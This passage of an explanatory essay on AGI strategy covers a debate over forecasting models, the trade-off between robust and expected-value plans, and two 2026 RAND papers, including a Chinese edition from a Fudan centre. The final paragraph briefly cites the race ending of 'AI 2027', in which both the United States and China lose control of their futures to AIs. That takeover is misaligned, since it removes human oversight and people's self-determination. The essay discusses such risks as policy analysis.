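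Lifland largely agreed that people shouldn't do things that would turn out terribly if AGI took a long time. But he found Titotal's advice hard to follow without at least a vague idea of how likely different futures are, and asked which better model people should use. Others replied that having no model can be better than having a bad one. In the 2010s, European politicians defended austerity with an influential paper on government debt that became much less convincing after economists corrected a spreadsheet error. Another participant suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving the one behind *AI 2027* very little weight.

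Using many models works well for a government because officials can check each policy against every curve without choosing one. Transparency measures do reasonably well on all six of Titotal's curves, but a national project does so only on those in the middle of the range.

However, a plan can be called "robust" because it turns out tolerably in every plausible future, or only because it does well on average. In the table's example, when the chance of danger is 15 per cent, a national project that can't backfire is worth 0.15 × 200 − 0.85 × 30 = 4.5 on average, but it does harm in 85 futures out of 100. Titotal's warning about plans that go badly wrong counts against such a project, while someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction might accept those odds.

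### Planning for any course AI takes

Two RAND papers from 2026 look for strategies that don't depend on one forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than try to win the race to advanced AI or restrict its pace. That includes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter rivals whose AI-enabled forces are changing quickly.

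The strategy in *Rideout* doesn't depend on predicting when AGI will arrive, but it does depend on a well-prepared country being able to withstand the transition. If alignment takes years and takeoff takes only one, restricting the pace of AI development may be the only way to avoid disaster, and *Rideout* doesn't include that measure. The strategy fits best with a slow takeoff, or with AI that developers can correct as they go.

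*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency while living alongside it. It says this requires a global security architecture, because competing countries must be stable enough to build the institutions that keep people in charge. Predd and colleagues hope that agreeing on these two requirements for any good outcome will turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

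A centre at Fudan University also produced a Chinese version of the paper. Its introduction, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), singles out an interest that the paper attributes to both the United States and China: "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". A university centre doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but a negotiated slowdown would need a common interest of this kind.

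The shared interest in self-determination also fits both scenarios. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, both countries lose control of their futures to AIs. Aschenbrenner fears that America could lose control of its future to China, and the Chinese government could fear the same from an American victory. This interest could still lead to two national projects instead of a treaty, because each government could decide that building superintelligence first is the surest way to protect its self-determination. It favours a slowdown only if both governments fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear each other.
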